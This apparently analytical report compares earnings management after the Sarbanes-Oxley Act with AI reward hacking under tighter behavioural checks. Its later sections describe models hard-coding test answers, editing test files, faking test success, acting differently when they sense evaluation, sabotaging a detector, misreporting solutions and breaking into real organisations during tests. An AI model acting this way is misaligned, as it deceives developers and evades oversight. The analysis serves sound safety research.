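Now suppose she cancels a $2 million research project that would have brought in $3 million in today's money. The firm saves $2 million and gives up $3 million, so its owners are $1 million poorer, and no later accounting entry makes up for it. If the project would have brought in only $1.5 million, cancelling it makes them $0.5 million richer, even if she does it only to reach the target. The harm depends on what she cuts, and a manager who knows her business will presumably start with the weakest projects.

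If a reform led firms to give up $10 million of accrual manipulation and instead cancel $4 million of spending on projects worth $2 million more than they cost, total manipulation would fall by $6 million. But the owners would lose that $2 million, which they would not have lost through accrual manipulation.

Accrual manipulation also does harm. Inflated profits can attract money to a business that doesn't deserve it and lead to lawsuits. *Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management Activities around Seasoned Equity Offerings* (Cohen and Zarowin, 2008) cites a 2004 study by DuCharme, Malatesta and Sefcik of companies that sold new shares. Abnormal accruals were highest at the companies that investors later sued, and larger accruals went with larger settlements.

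### What happened after share offerings

Companies about to sell new shares have a reason to look profitable. Cohen and Zarowin studied 1,511 such offerings by listed American companies from 1987 to 2006. In the year of the offering, the median company had discretionary accruals of 1.5% of assets and abnormal production costs of 4.3%, while its discretionary expenses were only 0.4% below normal.

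They then compared each company's return on assets with that of its industry. The table gives the median gap in percentage points, for all the companies and for the 25% with the most extreme values of each measure.

| Group | Offering year | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | +3.1 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Discretionary accruals | +3.6 | −2.3 | −1.7 | −0.8 |
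| Combined real measure | +1.9 | −2.1 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Production costs | +2.7 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −1.9 |
| Discretionary expenses | +1.9 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −1.8 |

Over the three years after the offering, the shortfalls add up to about the same amount in the accrual group (4.8 points) and the combined real group (4.9 points). The apparent overproducers had a much larger shortfall of 8.1 points. The timing fits the theory a little better. By the third year, the accrual group had almost caught up with its industry, while the groups with extreme production costs or discretionary expenses were still almost two points behind. But the groups overlap, and the table includes no test of whether the differences between them are larger than chance would produce.

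The published article, *Accrual-based and real earnings management activities around seasoned equity offerings* (Cohen and Zarowin, 2010), makes the stronger claim that real earnings management caused a more severe decline in performance than accrual manipulation did. An analysis that separates the two methods could show this even if the simple medians don't.

Part of the decline would have happened without any manipulation. Return on assets divides profit by assets at the start of the year, so the money raised in the offering isn't counted until the following year. The median company had assets of $119 million and raised $53 million. If its profit had stayed the same, a return of 10% would have fallen to 6.9%. Companies also tend to sell shares after unusually good years, as Cohen and Zarowin acknowledge, and ordinary years tend to follow them. Both effects apply to every group, so the comparison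 between methods is more reliable than the decline.

*Managing for the Moment* (Kothari, Mizik and Roychowdhury, 2016) looked at share prices rather than profits after share offerings, to test whether accrual or real earnings management had led investors to overvalue the company. According to the summary in *Real Activities Manipulation and Firm Valuation*, the more a company appeared to use real earnings management at the time of the offering, the worse its shares did in the long run.

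Poor returns hurt the people who bought the new shares, but they don't measure what the company lost. If buyers overpaid by $10 million, the existing shareholders gained most of that, and only the damage to the business is a loss to everyone. Researchers also disagree about whether inflated accruals fool buyers. Cohen and Zarowin describe a 2000 study by Shivakumar, who argued that investors expect companies to inflate their profits before an offering and allow for it.

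### Are manipulators worth less?

*Real Activities Manipulation and Firm Valuation* looks beyond offerings to 9,987 American companies from 1990 to 2013 (92,687 firm-years). It compares real earnings management with Tobin's Q, which is roughly the market value of a company's shares and debt divided by the book value of its assets. Companies that appeared to do more real earnings management had a lower Q than others in their industry.

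The sample is large, but we would expect nearly the same result without any manipulation. Accountants treat research and advertising as expenses, so a successful drug or brand adds to a company's market value but hardly at all to its book assets. Companies that spend heavily on research and advertising therefore tend to have a higher Q than those that spend little. Srivastava showed that the usual measures tend to class the low spenders as manipulators.

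Two other studies find a loss of value. In a 2010 article, Mizik found that cutting marketing and research to inflate earnings lowered a firm's long-term value on net, and that the stock market did not price such spending properly. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* comes closest to evaluating the shift itself. It finds that the increase in real earnings management after the Act reduced firm value and that investors were slow to notice. Investors did stop mispricing abnormal accruals, which is a real benefit, but the net effect still appeared to destroy value at the average firm. This finding concerns the change in methods, not the Act as a whole, and it assumes that real earnings management increased, which is in doubt.

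### Companies that reach the target and then do well

The main evidence against the view that cutting research to reach a target ruins a business comes from Gunny (2010). According to *Firm Life Cycle and Real-Activity Based Earnings Management* (Nagar and Radhakrishnan, 2015), she found that companies that used real earnings management to avoid reporting a loss went on to perform better.

Al-Shattarat, Hussainey and Al-Shattarat (2022), in *The impact of abnormal real earnings management to meet earnings benchmarks*, found the same in Britain from 2009 to 2015. Companies that manipulated their operations and reached zero profit or last year's profit later did better, while those that missed both targets despite manipulating later did worse. Al-Shattarat and colleagues argue that managers who expect good years use real earnings management to signal this to investors, because a bad year would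 otherwise make the company look weaker than it is.

A weakness of the measure is that it takes absolute values, so it counts overspending as manipulation too. The contrast also has a simpler reading. A company that cuts its budgets and still misses the target is probably in trouble, and its later results would be poor regardless of what it cut.

Gunny's result also has a comparison problem. Suppose two firms are each $2 million short of their earnings targets. One expects to earn $60 million next year because of a new product, so its finance director feels able to cancel a project that would have contributed $3 million of that. The firm earns $57 million. The other firm has no such prospects, accepts the shortfall and earns $50 million the next year. The firm that made the cut earns $7 million more, even though the cut lowered its profit by $3 million. To learn what a cut costs, a researcher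 needs to know how the same firm would have done without it.

Results also differ by earnings target. *Real Activities Manipulation and Firm Valuation* cites a 2009 study by Bhojraj and others of companies that beat analysts' forecasts with low-quality earnings. The companies' shares did poorly in the long run, and insiders tended to sell soon after the good news. Selling would be odd if the managers were signalling that better years were coming.

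### Can the two sets of results both be right?

Nagar and Radhakrishnan think the results for offerings and narrowly avoided losses differ because they involve different kinds of company. They used cash flows to classify American companies from 1987 to 2014. A growing company takes in cash from its operations and still raises more from investors, while a mature one pays cash back to them. Mature companies that used real earnings management to avoid a loss had a better return on assets than other mature companies, both the next year and over three years. Among growing companies, the advantage was weak after one year and absent after three.

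One study concludes that mature companies mostly cut things that were not worth doing, while growing companies cut to please the market. The evidence that these cuts harmed growing companies is thin, because those companies did no worse than their peers over three years and only failed to do better. The idea is still appealing, since a growing company has more good projects to lose.

The result also depends on the method. When Nagar and Radhakrishnan used performance-matched measures, companies did not appear to use real earnings management to avoid losses at any stage of their life cycle. When they sorted companies into stages by an older scheme, better performance followed real earnings management at new and growing companies, which is close to the opposite of the main finding.

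Vorst (2016) separates spending cuts by whether the company later reversed them. If a firm lowers its research budget from $40 million to $38 million and keeps it there, it may have decided that it was spending too much. If it goes back to $40 million the next year, it probably still needed the research and cut it to raise one year's profit. According to Al-Shattarat and colleagues, Vorst found that companies that reversed a cut had lower long-term operating performance on average, though this varied a lot with the managers' incentives and with what the cut cost.

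This is the more convincing way to reconcile the studies. Gunny's sample may include many companies that made sensible permanent cuts, which would raise the group's later profits, while Vorst's test excludes those companies. Reversing a cut restores the budget but doesn't recover the lost year of work. Some of the poor performance could still be a timing effect, because renewed spending lowers profit immediately and any benefit comes later. Real earnings management probably does harm when it interrupts spending that the firm needs, and some of what researchers count as real earnings management is probably just sensible cost-cutting.

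### How much fraud was there to prevent?

Congress passed the Act to prevent another Enron, not to stop real earnings management, so the benefit depends largely on how much fraud there was, including fraud that nobody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate this.

When Andersen failed, new auditors, journalists and short sellers all had reason to look for fraud at its former clients. Suppose they found all of it, and that fraud was equally common at other companies. If fraud was then exposed at 9% of the former clients and 3% of the other companies, ordinary scrutiny would catch only a third of frauds.

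Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

| Type of misconduct | Cases | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud detected by auditors | 21 | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
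| Securities fraud alleged in class actions | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement actions | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is that 33% of frauds come to light, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines the top two rows, because a new auditor is most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing by a third gives about 10% committing fraud in any year. Using the 47% for class actions instead would give 7%. These cases are allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent.

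The two groups do seem to have been comparable, because misconduct was discovered at similar rates in both from 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded. If the searchers missed some fraud at Andersen's former clients, the true amount of hidden fraud is even larger than estimated. But the estimate could also be too high. Auditors who took over Andersen clients in 2002 had good reason to insist on correcting doubtful entries, so some of the extra restatements may reflect caution instead of hidden misconduct. The estimate for frauds that auditors detected avoids most of this problem, but it is based on 21 cases.

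Other estimates are at least as high. *Fraud Power Laws* cites an estimate that 10% to 22% of firms misreport each year. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey of 169 finance chiefs at listed companies, which suggests that 18% of firms manage their earnings to misrepresent performance, a broader category than fraud.

### What the Act had to achieve

Dyck and colleagues estimated the cost of fraud using two figures from earlier research. A company loses about 25% of its share value when a fraud is discovered, mostly because customers, suppliers and investors stop trusting it. An undetected fraud costs 10.9% of share value, for example through bad deals that managers make to cover it up. The weighted average across detected and undetected frauds is 15.6%. With 10% of companies committing fraud, the yearly loss is 1.6% of the value of all American shares, or $254 billion in 2004.

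Complying with the Act cost an estimated $3.8 million per company, or $19.9 billion a year for 5,226 companies. Reducing the share of companies that commit fraud from 10% to 9% would save $25 billion, so the Act had to prevent roughly one fraud in ten to pay for itself. The calculation leaves out losses to lenders and employees, which would strengthen the case for the Act, and any increase in real earnings management, which would weaken it.

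The estimated saving of $25 billion is probably too high. A company suffers the 25% loss once, when the fraud comes to light, but the calculation counts that loss in every year of the fraud. The frauds in the class-action data lasted almost two years on average. Spreading the loss over that time reduces the saving to about $18.5 billion and raises the break-even point from 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

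Dyck and colleagues don't claim to know whether fraud fell by that much, but their estimates of fraud in separate periods, as a share of large companies, give some idea.

| Measure | 1998–1999 | 2000–2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged securities fraud | 8.7% | 14.6% | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| SEC enforcement actions | 5.9% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 6.0% |
| Restated accounts | 21.7% | 36.2% | 55.2% | 54.2% |

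Alleged fraud halved after the scandal years, but it tends to rise in booms and fall afterwards. Compared with the late 1990s, it was down by 1.7 points, which would be enough to make the reform worthwhile, but misconduct that led to SEC action was unchanged. Restatements rose sharply, perhaps because stricter auditors found more errors. The estimates assume that a third of misconduct comes to light in every period. If the Act raised that share, as it should have, the true level of misconduct in the later years was lower than the table shows.

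### Setting the harm against the benefit

If the Act caused the whole 1.7-point fall in alleged fraud, the gain after compliance costs would be between $12 billion and $24 billion a year, depending on whether one corrects for the length of frauds. The lower figure is 0.08% of the value of all shares in 2004, or about $400,000 a year for a company worth $500 million. Cancelling the $2 million project worth $3 million costs such a company's owners $1 million. To wipe out the gain, about two in five companies would have to make a cut that harmful every year, beyond what they did before the Act, which is hard to believe. But if the Act reduced fraud by only one point, there is little or no gain, and even a small increase in real earnings management would make the reform a net loss.

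A proper comparison of the two methods would need four numbers: how far accrual manipulation fell, how far real earnings management rose, and how much a dollar of each costs owners. Researchers have measured the fall in accruals from their 2000 and 2001 levels reasonably well, though not all of that fall came from less manipulation. Some of their estimates show real earnings management rising, and others show it falling. They have studied the harm by comparing how groups of companies later performed, but that does not give a cost per dollar of profit.

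In the earlier cost models, whether the shift hurts owners depends on the missing numbers. If managers insist on reaching a target, they replace each dollar of accruals they give up with a dollar of real actions, so the shift hurts owners whenever a dollar of real actions does more harm than a dollar of accruals. In the version with a share price and no target, accruals fall by 4.3 and real actions rise by 0.8, so the shift hurts owners only if a dollar of real actions does more than five times as much harm. If stricter checks make managers give up on the target, both methods disappear and owners gain regardless of which does more harm.

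The Act seems somewhat more likely than not to have been worth its cost for large companies, because fraud was so expensive that preventing a little of it would have paid for a lot of auditing. This assumes that the Act caused a decline in fraud that may instead have come from fear after Enron. The case is weaker for small companies, because compliance is expensive relative to their size, and Iliev found that section 404 reduced their market value on balance.

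## How far does the comparison between managers and AI models hold?

Developers and outside testers judge an AI model mostly by what they can see it do, much as auditors judge a manager by her accounts. The comparison works best when developers reward a result in training but check only some of the ways to reach it. It is weakest on motives, because training may change what a model is inclined to do, while an audit doesn't change the profit a manager wants.

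A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Its developer then sets it tasks, gives each result a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Before release, evaluators run the model on further tasks to see how it behaves. A behavioural check is any test, monitor or training signal based on a model's observed behaviour.

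Models sometimes score well in ways their designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 if the model's program passes ten automated tests and 0 if it doesn't. A model that can't write the program might hard-code the answers, so that its program recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Or it might edit the file that runs the tests. NIST, the US standards agency, says that scoring in evaluations also needs to resist this kind of gaming.

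### Matching the parts

| Accounting | AI model |
|---|---|
| Earnings target | High training reward |
| Accrual manipulation | Misbehaviour that the checks cover |
| Real earnings management | Misbehaviour that earns reward but that the checks miss |
| Auditor | Evaluator or monitor |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | A new test or penalty |

The comparison applies only to unchecked misbehaviour that earns reward. Cutting research spending helps a manager because it raises profit. If a model is sometimes rude to users and rudeness earns no reward, a penalty for hard-coding won't make it ruder.

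The coding task resembles the cost model with a fixed target, because a near miss earns no reward. If developers penalise hard-coding, editing the test file still earns the full reward. Other tasks give a little more reward for each small improvement. They are closer to the case of the manager with a fixed gain per dollar, who did not cut more research when accruals became riskier.

AI safety researchers don't seem to have drawn this analogy with the accounting case. Wang and Huang (2026) come fairly close in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They observe that new forms of gaming tend to follow each fix for reward hacking, and compare this with regulatory arbitrage, in which financial firms move business to wherever the rules are looser.

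### Would the accounting result carry over?

The result carries over to AI models only if four conditions hold. The pressure for a high score must remain after the check tightens, there must be another way to get that score, the check must not cover that other way, and the model or its training must adapt.

The pressure usually remains during training, since developers who penalise one trick keep rewarding the model for finishing tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) concludes that AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) still often cheat on tests of their work, sometimes after being told not to. But once training ends, the model receives no further reward, so any pressure on it comes from habits or aims it acquired in training, whereas a manager faces a new target every quarter.

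There is often another way to score well. Wang and Huang count the separate respects in which an agent's work can be good or bad. Each tool the agent can use adds at least one, and so does each pair of tools that affect each other. If half of all pairs do, the total is about 33 for an agent with 10 tools and 115 for an agent with 20. Most are probably not opportunities to cheat, but some may be. With more training, a model may also learn to write the program instead of cheating, whereas a finance director who is $2 million short in November can rarely earn the money honestly by December.

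Checks on AI models leave gaps for different reasons than audits do. Auditors don't rule on research budgets because they know that isn't their job. Evaluators can add a test for any behaviour they think of, so no gap has to be permanent, but they may not know where the gaps are. Wang and Huang also expect the work of checking every combination of tools to grow much faster than the number of tools.

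AI models can adapt to checks in two ways. During training, a penalty can make one trick less common while the reward makes another more common, without any planning by the model. After training, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. A test can reshape a model only if someone uses the results to train it or to choose between versions.

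A system can adapt to a check without wanting to deceive anyone. Luke Muehlhauser traces one example to work published in 2001 on digital evolution, in which small programs copy themselves with random changes. Charles Ofria tested the programs in a separate environment and removed any that copied themselves too quickly. The programs that survived were the ones that stopped copying themselves in the test but copied as usual outside it.

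### Removed, left in place or moved

Suppose a model hard-codes its answers on 10% of coding tasks and edits the test file on another 4%. Its developer then starts to penalise hard-coding but does not check the test file.

| Outcome | Hard-coding (checked) | Editing the test file (unchecked) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem removed | 10% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| Left in place | 10% → 0% | 4% → 4% |
| Moved | 10% → 0% | 4% → 9% |

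A developer who looks only for hard-coding sees the same improvement in every case. Only the bottom row matches substitution in accounting, where managers cut more research because manipulating accruals has become riskier. Even in that row, total cheating falls from 14% to 9%. Telling the outcomes apart requires measuring how often the model edits the test file both before and after the penalty. A rate of 4% afterwards, on its own, would show a problem but not that the penalty made it worse.

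A test can miss a problem without making it worse. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, compares models that behave differently in tests with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test. The comparison fits evaluation awareness well, but the laboratory test presumably didn't make the cars dirtier on the road than they would have been without it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* gives a hypothetical example in which a model refuses every harmful prompt in an audit, but a user easily bypasses its safeguards the next day. Nothing in that example suggests that the audit made the model worse.

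*Is suppressing AI anti-patterns making them more dangerous?* argues that safety training leaves harmful behaviour dormant in a model, and compares this with fire suppression in American forests, where unburnt fuel built up for decades. That build-up sounds more like the bottom row, but the paper claims only that the behaviour survives training, not that it increases.

Better concealment is harder to classify. If a penalty makes a model replace ten crude lies with ten careful ones, it has shifted the problem by increasing the number of careful lies. If the model always told both kinds and now tells only careful lies, the penalty has removed only the crude ones. The developer would find no lies in either case.

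### Can training change the motive?

An audit makes accrual manipulation riskier but doesn't give the manager a reason to care less about her earnings target. Training acts on the model itself, so a penalty for one kind of cheating might make the model less inclined to cheat in any way. However, *How Scrutinizing Honest Managers Encourages Earnings Management*, a 2021 article by Hobson and Stirnkorb on Columbia Law School's blog, suggests that scrutiny can affect managers' attitudes too.

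Wang and Huang's model allows for this. An AI agent divides limited effort between several qualities of its work. A number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the score drives its behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real goals. The agent gives each quality a weight of

λr + (1 − λ)w if the developer scores it, or (1 − λ)w if the developer does not,

where r is the reward for that quality and w is its true importance. They prove that unscored qualities never get more effort than they should, and usually get less.

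Their proof compares the agent with an ideal one, but the formula also shows what a new check could do. In an invented example, a program's speed, accuracy and security matter equally, r and w are both 1, and the agent has 100 units of effort. Each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the effort the agent spends on each is proportional to the square of its weight.

| What the developer scores | λ | Speed | Accuracy | Security |
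|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.5 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Speed and accuracy | 0.5 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Speed and accuracy | 0.25 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 22.0 |

With λ at 0.5, a new check on accuracy reduces the effort spent on security by a third. The program still improves slightly overall, because accuracy gains more than the other two qualities lose. But if training also lowers λ to 0.25, security gets more effort than it did before the new check. A check can therefore move a problem or shrink it, depending on what else training does to the model.

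The model describes neglect, which is milder than the deliberate manipulation in accounting. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises a similar concern, that AIs aiming to score well would do good work only where people can easily verify it.

### Why training may favour what the check misses

In *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Ajeya Cotra describes two opposing views of what penalties do. On one view, training is like raising a child. Adults catch most of a child's dishonesty while she is young, and she grows up with a general sense that going behind people's backs is wrong or doesn't work. On the other, even one mistake in 10,000 gives an advantage to a model that exploits it. Cotra says it is very unclear which view is right. She worries that a penalised model may only become more patient and careful, because the developer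 would stop seeing the behaviour whether the model had given it up or learned to hide it.

Suppose a model scores 1 for cheating unnoticed, −1 for cheating that developers notice, and 0 for failing honestly. If developers notice 99% of cheating, a model that always cheats averages −0.98 per task. A model that cheats only on the 1% of tasks where they won't notice averages 0.01. If they miss one case in 10,000, that average falls to 0.0001. Better detection shrinks the advantage of selective cheating but never reverses it. The two views therefore differ on whether a model can learn from so small an advantage in training, and whether it can tell which cases the developers will miss. A general habit of honesty may be easier to learn than selective cheating.

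Steven Byrnes takes the pessimistic side in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*. He argues that when the reward depends only on visible behaviour, a penalty for stealing is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught stealing, and that models will end up avoiding only getting caught. He mainly discusses hypothetical future systems that learn somewhat like brains, but he extends the argument to language models that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning.

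Readers of his post replied that training rewards actions over a limited period, so a scheme that succeeds much later gets no reward. They added that monitors can be imperfect as long as the model cannot exploit them systematically. Both are reasonable objections to the prediction that models will plot to seize power. But the first gives little reason to doubt that a model would move from hard-coding to editing the test file, because the reward for that comes within a single task.

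### A model may have no lasting aim

The finance director wants to reach the target in November and still wants to in December, but an AI model may have no similarly lasting goal. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an economic model of an AI agent in a firm, gives the agent a manager's motive by assumption. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a score from an unauthorised task, so it diverts some of its capacity to raising the score.

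Cotra distinguishes models that care about what people really want, models that only want approval, and models that behave well to serve some other goal. All three could perform equally well in training. A model might also have no general aim, only a collection of habits, such as hard-coding when a coding task is difficult. Once training stops, such a model wouldn't look for a new trick the way a manager would, though further training could still give it one.

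### What developers can do that auditors can't

Motive is hard to establish in real earnings management because nobody can rerun a firm's November without the shortfall to see whether the finance director would still have cancelled the project. Developers can partly test a model's motive by running the same task 10,000 times when editing the test file would earn a better score and 10,000 times when it wouldn't. If the model edits the file in 12% of the runs with the incentive and 10% of those without it, the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

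This works only if the model behaves in the experiment as it would elsewhere. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* examines whether a tester could keep an AI from knowing if a task is real or part of a test. Managers always know that the accounts they publish are real.

Developers can also examine a model's internal calculations. According to Quartz, when Anthropic suppressed a model's internal sense of being tested, misbehaviour increased in some cases. An auditor cannot do this to a finance director. But an internal signal is also a check, and if developers train a model not to produce that signal, they may lose the warning without removing its cause. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which is partly about monitors that read a model's written reasoning, argues that checks are much more useful for evaluation if developers keep them out of training.

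### The developer as the manager

The company that builds a model may resemble the manager more than the model does. It has lasting commercial aims, employs people who read the rules, and wants good results on published tests. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu of how organisations respond when regulators turn a broad goal into a specific test, such as one with a crash-test dummy. Wu found that organisations without strong internal alignment overwhelmingly worked towards the test and neglected the wider goal.

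Several writers already apply the history of auditing to AI developers. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, argues that the AI industry resembles American companies before the Act because developers report on their own safety without independent verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares financial statements with system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its test results. It warns that audit criteria could turn into box-ticking that companies can game, but its discussion of financial auditing doesn't mention real earnings management.

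All four conditions could plausibly hold for a developer. If outsiders tested only the models it released, it could keep a riskier model for internal use and still gain a commercial advantage from it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use too, which would close that gap.

A developer's response to an outside test could also cause a shift in the model. If evaluators run the test only once, after training, the test itself cannot change what the model has learned. But a developer who needs to pass next time may add similar tasks to the model's training, which will then favour whatever behaviour passes.

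## What happens in AI models when behavioural checks are tightened?

An AI model trained to behave well in one kind of task can still misbehave in another. The clearest demonstration comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues deliberately produced a model that cheats. They taught it ways to fool automated tests, such as ending the test program early with a signal that means success, then trained it on real coding tasks where these tricks earned the reward.

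The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had intended. It also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, for example by cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time.

The model then went through ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

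The safety training removed the misbehaviour from chat but not from agentic work. This doesn't suggest that the problem moved from chat to agentic work, since the model gained nothing from sabotage.

### Remedies that worked more broadly

Preventing the model from learning to cheat, by closing the loopholes or penalising their use, worked. Safety training on a wider range of tasks also worked, by extending the check to tasks it had not covered.

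In the other successful remedy, which an accounting regulator would be unlikely to try, the researchers changed a line in the model's instructions during training to tell it that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the coding tasks, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think a model that cheats against its developers' wishes learns to associate cheating with being badly behaved in general, while a model that cheats with permission mostly just learns how to cheat on the tasks.

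Preventing the cheating also prevented the sabotage, whereas in accounting one form of manipulation replaced another. The exact rates are a poor guide to ordinary models, though, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks they knew a model could exploit.

### Fewer covert actions, or better recognition of tests?

A model can also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues looked for this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They trained OpenAI's models to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. Then they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 test environments that differed from the training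 tasks.

The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%, which is good evidence that the training worked beyond the tasks it used. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and when the researchers varied this awareness, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were in a test. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the fall.

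Test recognition probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Suppose a model acts covertly in 13% of the tests it fails to recognise and in none of those it recognises. Its overall rate would fall to 0.4% only if it recognised 97% of the tests. That is possible, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, but 97% would be a very high rate of recognition.

Evaluation awareness also has causes other than safety training. In a training run that focused on capabilities, the share of cases in which the model showed awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%, and tighter safety checks did not cause that rise. A model that gets better at solving problems presumably also gets better at noticing when a problem looks artificial.

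The training removed most covert actions on the tests, but its effect in ordinary use is less certain, because that is where a model is least likely to think someone is testing it.

### When awareness makes a model look worse

In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI reported a case in which a model that spotted a test behaved worse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how six models behaved on a test of whether a model respects warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

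| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Success at respecting warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use | Higher for all six models |

The model's success depended on what it thought the test was for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test concerned warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought it was being tested on resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. In the second case, it presumably took the warning for one of the planted instructions and ignored it.

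The match between tests and real cases was only approximate, and six models are a small sample. Hsu and Arnesen also didn't test the effect of tightening a check, so their study can't show that doing so shifts misbehaviour elsewhere. But it makes the other studies harder to interpret. A lower rate of misbehaviour on a test could mean that the model behaves better, that it recognises the test, or that it has become better at predicting what the testers want.

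OpenAI has found that each generation of models is more aware of being tested, Infobae reports, so a test that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This seems sensible as long as developers don't meet the thresholds by training models to stop mentioning their suspicions.

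*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests removing details of particular tests and training methods from the text that models learn from. Cam cites models that reasoned in detail about how training would reinforce their behaviour. The proposal would target models' awareness of tests and training rather than their mentions of it. But Cam says the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and a capable model might still recognise an artificial task without having read about it.

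### A model that avoids the obvious traps

The closest recent example of a problem that remained outside a check comes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested the model on tasks that offer a model a shortcut it shouldn't take. Its cheating rate was close to zero on almost every task, but two tasks raised the average to about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

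In the remaining cases, which at first looked like errors by the automated grader, Fable 5.2 had misreported its own solutions. It claimed to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences affected what the code did. It also exploited a weak scoring system in an ordinary programming task. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, exaggerates and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and is much better only at avoiding recognisable traps.

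peralice then took a trap on which the models did cheat and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Adding a line that said somebody was watching hardly changed the older model's behaviour, but it cut the newer model's cheating by about four fifths. Even without the line, the newer model cheated less than the older one, so not all of the improvement depends on being told about monitoring. The line might also work as a reminder to behave, much as a sign about shoplifting might deter someone who already knew about the cameras.

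If peralice is right, the problem stayed where it was. But Opus 5.5 is only a rough stand-in for a version of Fable 5.2 that lacks whatever training made it avoid traps, so some of the problem could have moved. peralice also did the work in a couple of days and tested only the change in wording that looked most revealing in earlier experiments.

Other tests give very different cheating rates for the same models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured reward hacking at 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Depending on the test, Opus 5.5 cheats about 4%, 11% or 30% of the time. These figures could all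 be correct, because the tests offer different opportunities to cheat. But a developer could reduce the rate on one test and learn very little about the rates on the others.

The differences between developers are too large for the choice of test alone to explain. Gray Swan found reward hacking in 62.8% of cases for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the Center for AI Safety gave an unspecified Gemini model a 75% probability of cheating. Some developers have evidently produced models that cheat much less than others do, at least in the situations that testers check.

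### Problems that audits missed

A check may also miss a problem because nobody thought to look for it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe.

It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour. In one, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice system, but the testers have made sure that no permitted method works. The model is then in much the same position as the finance director in November, which makes this a better test of how it acts under pressure than a task it can solve.

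Anthropic could not find a single cause of the incidents, but it found that biased reasoning had declined across its production models over time. It suspects, with some evidence, that newer training environments caused the decline. If so, training reduced a fault that the earlier audits had not been designed to catch, which is the opposite of the shift in earnings management after Sarbanes-Oxley.

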